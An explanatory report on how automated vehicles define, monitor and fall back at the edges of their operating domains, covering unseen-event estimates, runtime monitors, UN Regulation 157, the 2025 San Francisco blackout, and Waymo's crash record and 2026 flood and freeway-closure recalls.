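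*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows that the estimated share of activity in poorly covered types rises when the same recordings are divided more finely. The recordings came from motion sensors worn on the body. Counting only the activity, such as walking, gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in types with fewer than five recordings.

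Comparing a wide domain with a narrow one is therefore fair only if the company uses the same list of types for both. A company could produce a reassuring figure by merging types until few appeared only once.

Companies may also be tempted to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop after a lucky run. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on records of AI coding agents that contained 538 types of failure. Reaching 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10 per cent took an average of 3,045 test sessions. A driverless car would need a limit much lower than 10 per cent, and therefore much more testing.

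### The heavy-tail argument

Even if engineers can fix each new type of event, continuing to drive and fix may not leave only a few. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives one example in which this approach works and one in which it doesn't. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles.

| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
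| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| What the company sees in testing | Every type, about ten times each | About 1 per cent of the types |
| Miles per surprise after fixing everything seen | Potentially no more surprises | 1.01 million |

The engineers may be able to fix everything if there are few types, but if there are many, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes improve the vehicle by only 1 per cent. Statisticians call the distribution with many types *heavy-tailed*, meaning that each rare type is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they make up much of the risk.

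The Good–Turing estimate differs between these cases, although the company sees about 1,000 surprises in each. With few types, almost none appears only once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be a familiar one. With many types, about 990 appear only once, so the next surprise has about a 99 per cent chance of being new. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a result that the method becomes accurate for certain heavy-tailed distributions as the data grow, though it can fail for others. But with many types, the estimate stays high however hard the engineers work.

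Koopman's numbers are illustrations, and in 2018 he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in the title of his slide about the real world. Still, there are reasons to take the idea of a heavy tail seriously. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, observe that there is always another type of traffic scenario to find. Koopman later stressed that a surprise can consist entirely of familiar things, such as a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian. A person resting a hand on a signpost means something different from a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. After stopping and giving way, a car should drive on past the person, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow".

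Even if the number of types is finite, searching for them may cost too much. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that a heavy tail could make it economically infeasible to find enough unknown hazards to be confident that a vehicle is safe. Koopman also cautions that retraining a model on a difficult case does not always fix the problem.

The main reply is that a narrow domain reduces the number of rare situations a vehicle can meet. Koopman and Fratrik themselves note that many vehicles won't have to deal with everything on their long lists if they can adopt limited domains. An engineer also has to discover a fault before fixing it, whereas keeping a vehicle away from pedestrians removes every surprise that involves a pedestrian, including those nobody has thought of.

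Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 types of surprise in Koopman's example can happen only on ordinary roads and the other 40,000 only on motorways, and that half the vehicle's miles are on motorways. Restricting the vehicle to motorways would make each type of motorway surprise twice as frequent per mile, because it would do all its driving there. It would meet a surprise every 1.25 million miles instead of every million. This gain is modest but much larger than the gain from the billion miles of testing, and it doesn't require anyone to discover any of the 60,000 types.

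How much a restriction helps depends on whether it removes types of event or only miles of driving. Halving a city's geofence may halve the driving, but parades, escaped dogs and burst water mains can occur in either half, so the vehicle would still meet about as many surprises per mile. Excluding all roads with pedestrians removes a large class of events from every mile the vehicle still drives. A domain that covers a small area can therefore contain more kinds of rare event than a large one that consists only of motorways.

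Even with these restrictions, too many types of rare situation may remain for engineers to deal with them all. In the motorway example, 40,000 types are left, and another billion miles of testing would reveal only about 2 per cent of them. The airport shuttle avoids this problem because its barriers keep out nearly everything unexpected. A robotaxi has to drive on open city streets to be useful as a taxi, so it cannot be isolated in this way. Koopman believes that, outside highly constrained limits, robotaxis currently need remote assistants to deal with situations their training missed. The assistants can help only if the vehicle detects that it needs them, which he considers a huge technical challenge because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

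## How a vehicle detects the edge of its domain and what it does there

An automated vehicle continually measures the conditions listed in its domain specification, compares them with the limits and tries to predict whether it is about to cross one. If it is, it starts a fallback. For example, a robotaxi that must not drive in more than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour might measure 1.8, predict from the trend that it will reach the limit in four minutes, and look for somewhere to park.

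Any of these steps can fail. The sensor may misread the rain, a cloudburst may arrive faster than the trend suggests, or there may be nowhere to park.

### How the vehicle can know each condition

How well a vehicle can check a limit depends on where its information comes from.

| Source | Conditions it can cover | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Map and position | Geofence, road type, tunnels, motorway exits | The map is out of date or the position is wrong |
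| On-board sensors and clock | The vehicle's own speed, light, visible lane markings, time of day | The sensor is dirty, broken or easily confused |
| Outside feeds | Forecast rain, road closures, flood warnings | The information is late, covers too wide an area or doesn't arrive |
| None | Ice around the next bend, oil on a dark road | The vehicle cannot check the limit before it gets there |

A geofence is among the easiest limits to check, because the vehicle's map shows the boundary from kilometres away. Rain is harder to check, and Torens, Gupta and colleagues suggest in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* that an aircraft may have to get its weather from external data instead of judging for itself how hard it is raining. But a forecast is too coarse to describe conditions on a single street, and it can come too late, as weather alerts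 have for robotaxis in service.

A vehicle needs more than one source of data to check some conditions. A drone's satellite receiver, for example, gives its height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the drone also needs a terrain map to find its height above the ground. An error in the map becomes an error in that height.

Other conditions, such as "urban environment" or "cloudy", are concepts that no sensor measures directly, but engineers can define them in terms of things that sensors do measure. For example, one language for describing domains, cited by Torens and colleagues, can define "light rain" as a droplet size and a rain rate that are each below a set threshold. Such a definition doesn't help if the vehicle lacks the sensors to check it. Engineers can easily exclude cobblestones from a domain, but a vehicle may have trouble telling them from concrete.

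Torens and colleagues conclude that a vehicle cannot safely use a machine-learning component if it cannot determine a condition the component depends on. The same applies when a sensor breaks. In Shakeri's formal definition, a vehicle is always either inside or outside its domain, but a working monitor must also handle cases where the vehicle's status is unknown. The cautious choice is to treat those cases as outside the domain.

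When a vehicle cannot measure a condition, its maker can sometimes set a limit on a related condition that the vehicle can measure. For example, if the vehicle cannot measure ice on the road ahead, the maker can ban driving below 3 °C. This would also keep the vehicle off many cold, dry roads that it could have driven on safely.

### Rules written from the specification

The simplest domain monitor is a list of rules copied from the specification. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, several of them at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built a tool chain that writes these rules automatically. In one of their examples, a drone standing in for an air taxi uses software to look for people on the landing pad. The software was trained on images taken at heights of 20 to 50 metres, at speeds of up to 10 metres per second and with the drone tilted by no more than 10 degrees, and those limits became the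 domain. People would look too small for the software from higher up and too big from lower down.

The process has four steps:

1. Engineers enter the limits in a modelling program. They can add warning limits inside the real ones, such as 25 and 45 metres for height.
2. The program exports the domain as a YAML file.
3. A second program translates each limit into a *trigger* in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. A trigger consists of a condition and a message, for example that the height has exceeded its upper limit.
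4. An engineer matches each quantity in the domain to the right stream of data.

The last step was still manual, and it is easy to get wrong. The domain gave height in metres above the ground, but the drone's log recorded it in millimetres above sea level. If the engineer forgets to convert between them, every height comparison is meaningless, even if the rules are correct.

Torens and colleagues tried the rules on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737. In the simulation, a script changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft out of its domain. RTLola can also run on board during flight, and DLR has integrated it into its ARTIS fleet of drones, according to the biography that accompanies Torfah's *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*.

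Comparing a height with 50 metres rarely goes wrong, but it is harder to tell whether 50 metres is a useful limit. Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested this with the same kind of drone in October 2022 (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). They made 12 flights over an airfield where mannequins stood in for people, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. They measured how well the software found the mannequins by its *precision*, the share of its detections that were correct, and its *recall*, the share of the mannequins that it found.

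| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits on height, speed and camera angle separated good conditions from bad ones. The size of the improvement is partly due to the test design, because half the flights were planned to break a limit, some by a wide margin. One flew at 80 metres, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Inside the domain, the software still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins. These scores measure the person detector, not how often a monitor misses a domain exit or raises a false alarm.

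On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone was flying at a permitted height and speed, so rules about flight could not have caught the fault. Checks on brightness, colour saturation or contrast could not have caught it either, because these hardly changed. But the blurred images contained far fewer sharp edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored at most 0.01 for edges, and the other images scored at least 0.1. A single threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly, but only because somebody had thought to measure edges.

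A vehicle therefore needs to check more than its declared conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining a domain monitor with two other checks. One compares each input with the training data, and could flag a cyclist towing a piano as unusual. The other looks for signs that the model is about to make a mistake, whether or not the input is unusual. Both are needed because unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, and a model may handle the cyclist correctly but miss an ordinary pedestrian.

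### Monitors that learn from failures

Engineers can also start from a system's failures and work back to the conditions that caused them. Torfah and Seshia's *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes this for "black-box" models, which engineers can run but can't usefully inspect. Their monitor takes a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe to use. A sequence can show a trend that a single reading can't, such as steadily worsening visibility.

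The method uses counterexamples, which are cases where the monitor's prediction is wrong. Suppose engineers want a monitor for a lane-keeping system. They run the system many times in a simulator, record when it drifts out of its lane, and train a monitor on the results. The first version may predict failure only in heavy rain. The engineers then search for runs that contradict its predictions, and find that the system also fails in light rain when the sun is low. They add those runs to the data and retrain the monitor. They repeat this until further tests find few enough wrong predictions.

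A monitor of this kind can discover dangerous combinations of conditions that nobody thought to write down, but it depends on what the simulator includes. If the simulator has no flooded roads, the system never fails on one in simulation, and the monitor will not learn to flag floods as dangerous. The monitor must also work from observations available on the road. A simulator can supply the exact rate of rainfall, but a car may have only images from a wet camera.

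There is no standard way yet for a vehicle to detect the edge of its domain. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, argues that existing methods neither express a domain directly in numbers nor offer a general way to monitor systems that rely on machine learning.

### Fuzzy monitors

An engineer may find it hard to tell why a learned monitor raised an alarm, especially if the monitor is a neural network. One monitor with readable rules is based on the ten groups of street images that Salvi and colleagues used to define a domain. Each group has a typical example, such as a clear night on a city street with low contrast, and a rule that predicts whether the object detector will miss something in such conditions.

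The monitor is "fuzzy" because present conditions can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. If *d* is their distance from the typical example and *σ* is the spread of the group, the degree of membership is:

*μ* = 1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²)

Conditions identical to the example have a membership of 1. At a distance of *σ* it falls to 0.5, and at 3*σ* to 0.1.

Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with several others on street images held out of training. All the images came from within their defined domain, and they assumed that a separate monitor would detect exits from it. In one test, the monitors had to catch only hazardous misses, those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

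| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | False alarms, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the hazards because it raised an alarm at nearly everything. The fuzzy monitor seldom interrupted the system but caught no hazards. Only about a dozen images contained a hazard, so the percentages in the middle column are very rough.

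A second test counted every missed object, so the monitors had far more misses to find. The fuzzy monitor caught about 4 per cent of the images with a miss, while random guessing caught about half. That random guessing found so many weakens Salvi and colleagues' argument that their monitor had little room to improve safety because they had already excluded the worst conditions from the domain. Their results are much stronger evidence that the fuzzy monitor keeps the system available than that it makes the system safer. The rules may still help engineers decide at the design stage which conditions to exclude.

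### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms, because a vehicle spends nearly all its time inside its domain. Suppose a car leaves its domain in 1 of every 1,000 road segments. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of the exits, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the segments where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 segments, the totals are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
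|---|---|---|
| 100 segments with an exit | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 segments without one | 999 | 98,901 |

The monitor raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 9 per cent, are real. If each segment is 100 metres long, the car has a false alarm about every 10 kilometres, or every six minutes at 100 kilometres per hour.

Detecting more of the exits would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught every exit, it would raise 100 real alarms and 999 false ones, so the share would still be about 9 per cent. To make half the alarms real, the maker has to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

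Requiring two alarms in a row is one way to reduce false alarms. If the errors in the two checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01 per cent and the detection rate to about 90 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the alarms would be real. But the errors usually aren't independent, because a shadow that looks like a flood in one image will probably look like one in the next.

Whether a 9 per cent chance is enough to justify stopping depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *M* the cost of driving on when it is, and *F* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when:

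*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If wrongly driving on is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent, so it should stop at 9 per cent. If driving on is only five times as harmful, the threshold is about 17 per cent, and the car should carry on. A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can therefore be worth having, provided that needless stops do little harm. That may well be the case on a quiet street. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, so the maker may prefer a milder response there, such as slowing down.

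False alarms also cause problems that are harder to measure. A driver who gets a needless warning every six minutes will probably start to ignore the warnings. A person could also cause false alarms on purpose. In the air taxi example, a false sighting of a person on the pad prevents a landing, and Torens and colleagues credit their reviewers with pointing out that an attacker could shut down the service by causing false sightings at many sites at once.

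### Switching on and off near a boundary

A vehicle close to a limit may cross it repeatedly. Suppose the limit on rain is 10 millimetres an hour and the sensor reads 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.2 over half a minute. A monitor that followed each reading would switch the system off, on and off again, although the rain had barely changed. In a Level 3 car, the driver would have to take over twice in that time.

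Engineers call this *chattering*. The usual remedy is to set separate limits for leaving and returning. The system might switch off above 10 millimetres and not switch on again until the rain had stayed below 8 for five minutes. With these readings it would switch off once and stay off. The drawback is that the system will sometimes be unavailable in weather it could handle.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues ask whether a component should be switched back on at all after leaving its domain. Keeping it off for the rest of the trip prevents it from repeatedly switching on and off, but if exits are frequent, the component will rarely be available. The maker then has to build a more capable component, provide a backup that is nearly as good, or restrict where the vehicle goes so that exits become rare.

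Losing the function in stages can also help. For the drone, the team proposed a warning light and a count of the images the monitor had rejected, including a count for the last 30 seconds, so that the pilot could see a problem developing. The pilot would always have the camera picture and could look for people on the pad without the software. In the tests, the monitor's output was only advisory because the team had not yet connected it to the autopilot.

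How much time a warning limit gives a vehicle depends on how fast conditions are changing. With a height limit of 50 metres and a warning at 45, a drone climbing at 1 metre per second has five seconds to react, and at 5 metres per second it has one. The margin must be at least the speed of the change multiplied by the time the fallback needs. This works for height, which changes smoothly, but not for conditions that change abruptly, such as when a road is dry on one side of a bridge and icy on the other.

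### How much warning a driver needs

ISO 34503 sets no requirements for monitoring, but the law does for some systems. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives along a motorway-type road and the driver must take over on request. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record, 2020).

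The original text limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. Since January 2023 the maximum has been 130 kilometres per hour, but a system may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Within these limits, the manufacturer must base the top speed it declares on how far ahead the system can detect things. The system must also lower its maximum speed when the weather or the state of its sensors requires it.

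The system has to check itself continually for failures and loss of detection range. After the car starts, for instance, the system must have detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range. This test is sensible because a dirty sensor may report an empty road when it can't detect distant objects.

If the system detects no vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane before a lane change, the regulation requires it to assume that one is just beyond sensor range, travelling at 30 kilometres per hour over the speed limit or at 160, whichever is lower. The system may start an ordinary lane change only if the assumed vehicle would have enough time to slow down gently. A later supplement, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists as adopted, restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

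The regulation distinguishes two sorts of event that require the driver to take over. A *planned event* is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit where the driver wants to leave. An *unplanned event* is likely to happen at some point, but its timing is unknown. Examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

The takeover period usually quoted for Regulation 157 is ten seconds. A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about 361 metres in that time, which is often beyond the range of its sensors. If the driver doesn't respond and the car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 217 metres to stop, for a total of about 578 metres.

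Avoiding a crash takes much less distance. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car can stop from 130 kilometres per hour in about 148 metres. If its sensors can reliably recognise a fallen load from 150 metres, the car can therefore stop in time, but it could give the driver only about four seconds' notice.

Ten seconds is therefore a realistic warning for a motorway exit, which is on the map, and for some kinds of weather, but not for a fallen load. The car has to deal with that by itself, as the regulation requires. An active system must manage all situations, including failures, and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. At up to 60 kilometres per hour, it must also avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour, even though pedestrians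 are banned from the road. At higher speeds it need only try to reduce the chance of a collision.

If rain suddenly exceeds the limit, the system will be driving outside its domain while it waits for the driver to respond, and then while the car comes to a stop. So it must be able to drive at least briefly in conditions beyond its declared limits. The maker can allow for this by declaring a narrower domain than the system can handle. If the car can cope with 10 millimetres of rain an hour, the declared limit might be 7.

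### Handing over, stopping and asking for help

Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off any film or game on its built-in screens when it asks the driver to take over. The driver then has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and take the controls. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, the procedure for reaching a minimal risk condition.

Under the regulation, the manoeuvre can end in an emergency lane, on the hard shoulder, on the ground beside the road, in the slowest lane or in the lane the car is already in. A car that stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance in slow traffic, but at motorway speeds a driver coming up behind may not realise in time that it has stopped. This is a good reason to require faster systems to be able to change lanes. Changing lanes is also risky, so the regulation allows it during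 the manoeuvre only if it reduces the overall danger, and normally not in the first three seconds.

An aircraft has fewer options, since it can't stop in the air unless it can hover. If an air taxi's software reports a person on the landing pad, the aircraft can wait and look again, go to another site or ask a pilot for help. All of these use energy, and Torens, Jünger and colleagues warn that a false alarm can become dangerous once the aircraft runs out of alternatives.

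A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it can only stop, or stop and ask for remote assistance. It gets that help only if it detects that it needs it, its data connection works and an assistant is free to answer. A company can employ far fewer assistants than it has cars as long as only a few cars need help at once, which is normally the case.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo cars froze mid-ride, and describes videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

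Waymo's cars treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and the company says they got through more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Occasionally, a car requested a "confirmation check" from a person before going, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). With so many signals out at once, these requests came in faster than Waymo's staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already congested.

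SFist's *Waymo Cars Were Looking for Human Remote Confirmations at Intersections During Blackout* (2025) describes the cars' confirmation requests as requests for staff to take remote control. Waymo's own description is closer to remote assistance, since the person only confirms that the car may proceed.

Waymo and its critics emphasise different causes of the gridlock. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) names the size of the power cut and the number of dead signals as the main causes, and the company acknowledges that its delays contributed. The figure of 7,000 junctions doesn't show how much they contributed, because it counts only the junctions handled successfully, and a few cars stuck at major junctions can hold up a lot of traffic.

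All of this could happen without a car leaving its domain. Waymo's declared limits concern the map, the type of road and the weather. A city street with dead traffic lights on a December evening satisfies all of them, so a monitor that checked only those limits would not have raised an alarm. The cars detected an unusual situation, and many of them responded as their designers intended, by waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. This caused trouble because so many cars did it at the same time.

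Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 800 cars on the road and staff who can answer 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute in total, and the staff answer immediately. Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every three minutes of driving. The staff now take ten minutes to get through all 800 cars, so each car spends three minutes driving and seven waiting, and about 560 cars are standing still at any moment.

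The staff in this example could keep up with 240 cars. Taking the other 560 off the road would end the queue, but only if those cars can find somewhere to park. Waymo did something similar as the blackout continued, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It also paused the service.

The earlier calculation about when to stop was based on the assumption that every needless stop does the same amount of harm. That is reasonable for one car on an ordinary day, but in a blackout every stopped car adds to the queue for help and to the traffic, so each stop does more harm than the one before. A level of caution that suits a single car can therefore be too high for a whole fleet.

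Stopped cars can also trap one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck nose to tail, helping the last one first achieves nothing because the cars ahead still block it. Assistants who handle each car's request separately may not notice this, so they need a view of the whole jam and a way to decide which car should move first.

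Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced a software update for its entire fleet that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. Fewer requests for confirmation should mean shorter queues. But some of those requests were presumably justified, for instance where a police officer was directing traffic by hand, and a car that makes fewer requests will have to handle such cases correctly without help.

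Koopman called on regulators to require proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block streets with rubble and damage the mobile network at the same time. The cars would then need more help than they did in December, with less chance of reaching anyone, and a car that stopped in the wrong place could block an ambulance.

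## How well robotaxi domains have worked in practice

Waymo says its cars crash far less often than human drivers in the same places. In 2026 its cars drove into floodwater, and they drove into closed freeway lanes or roadworks at least 24 times before California banned them from the state's freeways. Crash figures and records of such failures measure different things, and neither directly measures how much restricting the domain improves safety.

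### The crash record

In November 2026, Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury, as Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In June, the company claimed 92 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* gives the June figure as a thirteenfold reduction, or about 92 per cent, over more than 170 million miles.

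In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver against human driving in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from mandatory federal reports and human crashes from police records. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drove most, and raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

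These adjustments matter because a robotaxi that worked only in quiet suburbs could have a lower crash rate than the average driver without being any safer than local drivers. But they also involve judgement, for instance about how many crashes go unreported, and here the company being measured made the judgements. The underlying crash reports are public, so outsiders can analyse them independently. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, mentioned in the newspaper's article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. That supports the company's account of its progress, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

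Serious crashes are rare, so the percentages depend on small counts. Suppose a robotaxi fleet had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40. That is a reduction of about 92 per cent, and one crash fewer would make it 95 per cent. If the count varies only by chance, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 78 to 98 per cent. The fleet would almost certainly be safer than the human drivers, but a change from 92 to 95 per cent would be little evidence that it had become safer still.

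Deaths are even rarer. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would have about two deaths in 170 million miles, so a fleet with none might be much safer than average or just lucky.

### What the comparison leaves out

Crash records compare robotaxis with human drivers inside the same domain. They do not show how much the restriction itself contributes to safety, because the robotaxis do not drive outside the domain.

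Suppose a robotaxi has one injury crash per million miles on clear roads, compared with five for human drivers, and would have ten in snow, compared with eight. If the company excludes snow, its published crash rate will be 80 per cent below the human rate on clear roads, whether or not the exclusion is justified. The benefit of excluding snow depends on what passengers do instead. For every million miles the robotaxis would have driven in snow, the exclusion prevents ten crashes if passengers stay at home, but only two if they all take taxis with human drivers.

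Waymo can hold its cars back at certain hours or in bad weather, while human drivers stay on the road. Unless the human figures leave out the same hours, some of Waymo's apparent advantage over human drivers comes from avoiding difficult conditions. The size of this effect depends on how often Waymo holds cars back, and it is probably minor for a service that runs day and night in ordinary rain.

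Freeways are a bigger gap in the evidence. The journal comparison covered only surface streets, and Waymo did not open driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025. At the time, a Waymo software director said that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A safety problem on freeways would barely change an average that combines freeway miles with the much larger total from city streets.

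Crash records also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In June 2026, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents, that it was working on improvements for some of the issues, and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, a later CNN report carried by Scripps News. Hundreds of incidents are compatible with a very low crash rate over so many miles, but they still matter to safety engineers because a car that enters a work site without hitting anyone could hit someone the next time.

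### Floodwater in San Antonio, Atlanta and the Bay Area

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 kilometres per hour). It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The water swept the car away, according to Engadget. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters the weather was extreme and nobody was hurt.

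In San Antonio, a Waymo car detected floodwater at the edge of what it could handle but kept going. Its engineers had planned for water, unlike in the earlier hypothetical, where nobody had thought to list water depth. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. On faster roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane.

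Waymo did not explain in the filing why the defect was limited to faster roads. One possible reason is the trade-off, described earlier, between stopping needlessly and wrongly driving on. A car stopped on a fast road in a storm could itself cause a crash, so the software might require a higher probability of deep water before stopping there than on a quiet street. This is a guess, but it would explain the behaviour Waymo reported.

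Waymo narrowed its cars' approved scope of operation on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. A recall here is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and does not necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it did not have to wait for customers to install anything.

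The new limits were a stopgap, as Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA required an amended report once the remedy was ready. A company can narrow a domain quickly because it only has to know which roads and hours to avoid, and doesn't have to train the cars to handle them.

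Floods are difficult to exclude in advance. On 20 May, a Waymo car entered a flooded street in Atlanta before there was any flash-flood alert. A limit that depends on alerts cannot keep cars out of a flood that comes before the alert. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Pausing service across a whole city keeps cars out of floods without having to predict which streets will flood, but it also stops service on the dry streets.

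The trouble was not over by autumn. On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the Bay Area after cars stalled.

In San Antonio, the boundary was wrong because it still included roads where the cars would drive into water they had detected. In Atlanta, the boundary was better but relied on information that can arrive late. Neither case was very novel, since a company that runs thousands of cars in several southern cities should expect to meet flooded streets every year, even though they are rare on any one day in any one place.

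### Closed freeway lanes in the spring

Roadworks create a temporary boundary inside the domain's permanent one. A stretch of freeway may be in the domain in the afternoon and closed to traffic by ten at night, with the closure marked only by signs and cones. The map still shows an ordinary freeway unless someone has updated it.

Roadworks also remove much of what makes a freeway simple to drive on. Vehicles on freeways usually meet few pedestrians, but a work zone has people on foot in the traffic lanes, next to slow machinery and parked lorries.

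Waymo's cars drove into freeway closures 13 times in April and May, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The first six entries were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

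On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

| 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six passed closure signs into works in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had measures for closures |
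| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into works in the Bay Area | Stopped freeway rides, then issued a recall and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the approved scope on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway rides in all markets on 11 November |

The failures in Phoenix and the Bay Area need different remedies. In Phoenix, the cars did not detect the boundary, but whoever planned the ramp closures could have told Waymo when and where they would happen. Waymo could then have excluded those ramps before any car reached them. In the Bay Area, some cars may have detected the cones and driven through anyway because the software ranked another danger higher. Better maps and cameras would not correct that ranking.

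One couple described a ride through roadworks in May to CBS San Francisco. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade said the lanes were merging as their car approached, and that it sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased the car until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade told his fiancée that they were going to die. This is one passenger's account, and he could not see what the software was doing, but it shows how such an event can frighten passengers even when nobody is hurt.

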